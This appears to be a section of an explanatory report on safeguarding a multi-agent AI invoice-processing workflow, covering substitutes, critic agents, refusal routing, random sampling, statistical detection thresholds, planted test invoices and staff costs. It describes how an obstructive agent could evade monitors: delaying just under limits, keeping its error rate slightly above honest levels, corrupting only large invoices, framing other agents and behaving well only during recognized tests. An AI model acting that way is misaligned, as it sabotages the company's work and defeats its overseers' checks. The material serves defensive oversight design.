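An obstructive agent can take slightly under two days every time without triggering the substitute, and the invoice then takes almost 11 days. If all ten agents did this, the invoice would take almost 20 days. A limit of one day would prevent that, but it would also take work away from agents that are waiting for a slow supplier. The company should therefore track each agent's usual time as well as its missed deadlines.

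The company should send the substitute a few invoices every month to make sure it can do the work. The substitute shouldn't be a copy of the agent it replaces. For comparing amounts, the best substitute may be an ordinary program, and for approving a large payment it may be a person.

The company also has to decide what happens when an agent doesn't respond. Payment can go ahead without an account code, because someone can easily add it later. If an approval is missing, the request should go to the substitute, and silence should never count as approval.

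Substituting a second agent creates a new risk, because the company may pay twice if the first agent finishes late. The company should withdraw the first agent's permission before the second begins, and the payment software should accept each invoice only once. Agents shouldn't be able to declare one another late, since an obstructive agent could then take over the others' work. The workflow can instead use a clock that no agent controls to determine when one is late.

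### Recomputing and correcting the work

An ordinary program can recompute each total from the original invoice, compare it with the order and look up the bank account in a list that no agent can edit. It will probably make few of the same errors as a language model. But it can't judge whether a consultant did useful work, and if it takes its figures from the agent that reads the invoices, it will miss that agent's mistakes.

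For judgments that a program can't make, the company could use other agents as critics. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system of more than 50 agents that does this for financial analysis. In one task, the system compared nine invoices from three suppliers with a company's recorded expenses. A critic found that the first attempts had missed an invoice number, a date and an amount, and sent the work back until the fields were complete. The system matched eight invoices and correctly marked the ninth as awaiting payment.

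In such a task, a single agent found the correct discrepancy in 6 of 10 trials, and the team found it in 18 of 20. With so few trials, luck could explain much of the difference. Asking the single agent to verify its own work did not help, and in three of five trials it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also report on 522 sessions with real users. Critics asked for changes in 392 of them, and users rejected the final result in 41. The critics that checked code and charts accounted for 344 of the recoveries, and a final critic added only seven. The researchers estimate that another critic as good as the final one would rescue six more sessions. They were describing their own company's product, and they counted every session the user didn't reject as a success, even if it contained a mistake that nobody noticed.

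Repeated attempts made up 38.6 percent of the computing charges in the 392 sessions, adding 63 percent to the cost of the first attempts. They took up 21.8 percent of the processing time.

Each critic in this system can veto work on its own. After repeated rejections the case goes to the user, so a critic that rejects everything can't block the work forever, but it can waste many attempts and then take up much of the user's time. The researchers could not measure how often critics rejected good work. In the invoice workflow, two rejections should bring in a different reviewer, and a critic should have to name the field that is wrong.

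The company also needs a correction stage, because in McAllister and colleagues' experiment a fixer repaired nearly all the damage that would have remained with only a reviewer's report. The fixer should work from the original invoice and record every change. Because a faulty fixer could do harm, the recomputing program should run again after the fixer finishes, and a person should approve any change to a bank account.

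### Reopened decisions and open refusals

Suppose the approving agent, at step 9, sends an invoice back to step 3. The invoice goes through steps 3 to 8 again and returns for approval, which adds 7 days. If the agent does this twice, an invoice that should take 10 days takes 24.

The company can require new evidence, such as a corrected delivery note, before any agent reopens a finished step. It can allow one reopening per invoice and send any further request to a person. Only the affected step should run again, unless its result changes what the other steps need. These limits could block an honest agent that notices an old mistake but has no new document. That agent should still be able to report the mistake to the person, who can waive the rule.

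An agent that declines a task needs a similar route. In Shen and colleagues' teams, agents worked around teammates that refused, so the invoice workflow should not let other agents decide how to handle a refusal. An agent that thinks an invoice is a bribe should be able to stop it and state its reason, and a named member of staff should receive that reason unchanged. That person or a deputy should decide within a day, and no other agent should process the invoice before they do.

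This lets every agent delay any invoice by a day, and an obstructer could refuse them all. If an agent refuses 200 invoices from one supplier for the same reason, a person can decide on them all at once. If its reasons are vague or keep changing, the person can give its other invoices to a substitute and read a sample of the refusals. The company should not limit the number of refusals, because the agent might reach the limit on trivial cases before it came to the bribe.

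A manager under pressure to pay on time may overrule every refusal without reading it, and one complicit in the bribe will do so too. A second manager should therefore read a few of the overruled refusals each month.

### What a random sample can find

A company that can't examine every invoice can have a person check a random sample. Suppose an agent corrupts 20 of the month's 1,000 invoices and the person checks 100. Each corrupted invoice has a 90 percent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 20 are left out is about 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. The person therefore has an 88 percent chance of checking at least one corrupted invoice. If the agent corrupts only five, that chance falls to 41 percent, and the person would have to check about 350 invoices to raise it back to 88 percent.

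These figures assume that the person recognizes every corrupted invoice. If the person misses half of them, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 falls from 88 to 64 percent. Checking more carefully may therefore be better than checking more invoices, especially since people may become careless when they know there are other safeguards, as Sagan warned.

The sample of invoices that a person checks must also be unpredictable. If the person always checks Monday's, an agent can corrupt Tuesday's. The software should choose the sample at random after the agents have finished but before the company pays.

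Random checks give little protection against an agent that corrupts only the month's largest invoice, which has a 90 percent chance of going unchecked. The company could check its 50 largest invoices every month. If it has time for only 100 checks, this leaves 50 for the other 950 invoices, and the chance of finding at least one of 20 corrupted small ones falls to about 66 percent. That is usually a good trade if the large invoices account for most of the money.

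### Why small harm stays hidden longest

A faulty invoice doesn't show that anyone obstructed. If honest agents make mistakes in 2 percent of invoices, a sample of 100 will usually contain at least one faulty invoice, so the company has to judge whether an agent makes more mistakes than an honest one would.

To distinguish an agent with a 4 percent error rate from an honest agent with a 2 percent rate, the company must check about 390 invoices, which takes about four months at 100 checks a month. This assumes the company accepts a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm about an honest agent and a 20 percent chance of missing the less accurate one. In 390 invoices, the honest agent would make about 8 mistakes and the less accurate one about 16, and the company would raise the alarm at 13 mistakes.

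The table shows that the wait is longer when the harm is smaller. The last column gives the number of faulty invoices the agent produces, beyond an honest agent's 2 percent, before the company has checked enough invoices.

| Agent's error rate | Invoices to check | Time at 100 a month | Extra faulty invoices by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 40 | Under two weeks | About 30 |
| 4% | About 390 | 4 months | About 80 |
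| 3% | About 1,400 | 14 months | About 140 |

The agent that adds the fewest errors therefore does the most damage before anyone can be reasonably sure it is obstructing. Halving the extra error rate roughly quadruples the number of checks needed to detect it, so the total damage about doubles. A patient obstructer would choose a rate only slightly above the honest one. The company can reduce this loss by preventing errors at the start, for example with the recomputing program, which checks every invoice and can reject a wrong total without statistical evidence.

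The same 390 invoices can test all ten agents if the reviewer records which step caused each fault. But ten tests produce more false alarms than one. If all the agents are honest and each has a 5 percent chance of failing its test, the chance that at least one fails is about 40 percent.

### Responding to results

The company should decide in advance what it will do when an agent has too many errors, delays, refusals or reopened invoices. It should track all four, since an obstructer may switch from one to another. The response can depend entirely on these results, because an agent that misreads a tenth of its invoices should be moved to other work whether it is hostile, badly instructed or weak.

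A company can act on weaker evidence against an AI agent than against an employee. Moving invoices from one agent to another does little harm, even if the agent was honest, whereas dismissing an honest employee because of an unlucky sample would be unjust. If the company accepts a 20 percent chance of a false alarm instead of 5 percent, it needs about 200 checks instead of 390, and the wait falls from four months to two. With ten honest agents, though, it would get about two false alarms in each round of tests, so its first response should be mild, such as checking more of the flagged agent's invoices.

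If the extra checks confirm the problem, the company can give the work to a substitute agent and run some of the old invoices through both. Unlike a person, an agent can redo last month's work from the same starting point, with no memory of having done it. If both agents make the same mistakes, the cause may be the instructions, the supplier list or a fault that the two models share, and replacing the first agent wouldn't help.

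The company can also plant invoices with known faults to see whether the checking agents notice. These invoices should resemble real ones, because an agent might recognize an obvious test and behave well only during it. The payment software must be unable to pay the planted invoices.

An agent could exploit a rule that judges agents by their results. For example, one that handles invoices early in the sequence could plant faults that seem to come from a later agent, and the company would then replace the wrong one. Saving a copy of each invoice after every step lets the reviewer see where a fault began. If the cause remains unclear, the company should keep the records and inform the model's developer, who may be able to investigate.

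### What the safeguards cost

The safeguards take up staff time every month. With plausible figures for 1,000 invoices, the work might look like this:

| Work for staff | Cases a month | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Largest invoices | 50 | 6 | 5 |
| Refusals and repeated rejections | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Requests to reopen | 10 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total | | | 20 |

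Twenty hours of human work a month at $40 an hour costs $800. This pays for itself if it prevents 20 faulty payments a month that would each cost $40 to fix. Checking all 1,000 invoices by hand would take 100 hours and cost $4,000. The company must also pay for critics, substitutes and repeated attempts. Waiting for a person may delay some invoices by a day, which matters little if the supplier allows 30 days for payment.

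A smaller company should use a simpler workflow. If it receives 60 invoices a month and checks a tenth of them, it would need more than five years to check 390. One person can check all 60 in six hours. The company could let one agent read the invoices, have an ordinary program compare them with the orders, and leave approval to the person.

Even a large company may not need ten agents to process invoices. As in Kremer's model of production, ten steps that are each 99 percent reliable leave a fault in about a tenth of the invoices. Three such steps leave a fault in about 3 percent, and the company has seven fewer agents to watch. But an agent that combines several steps can do more harm on its own, so the company should still not let the same agent change a supplier's bank details and approve a payment.
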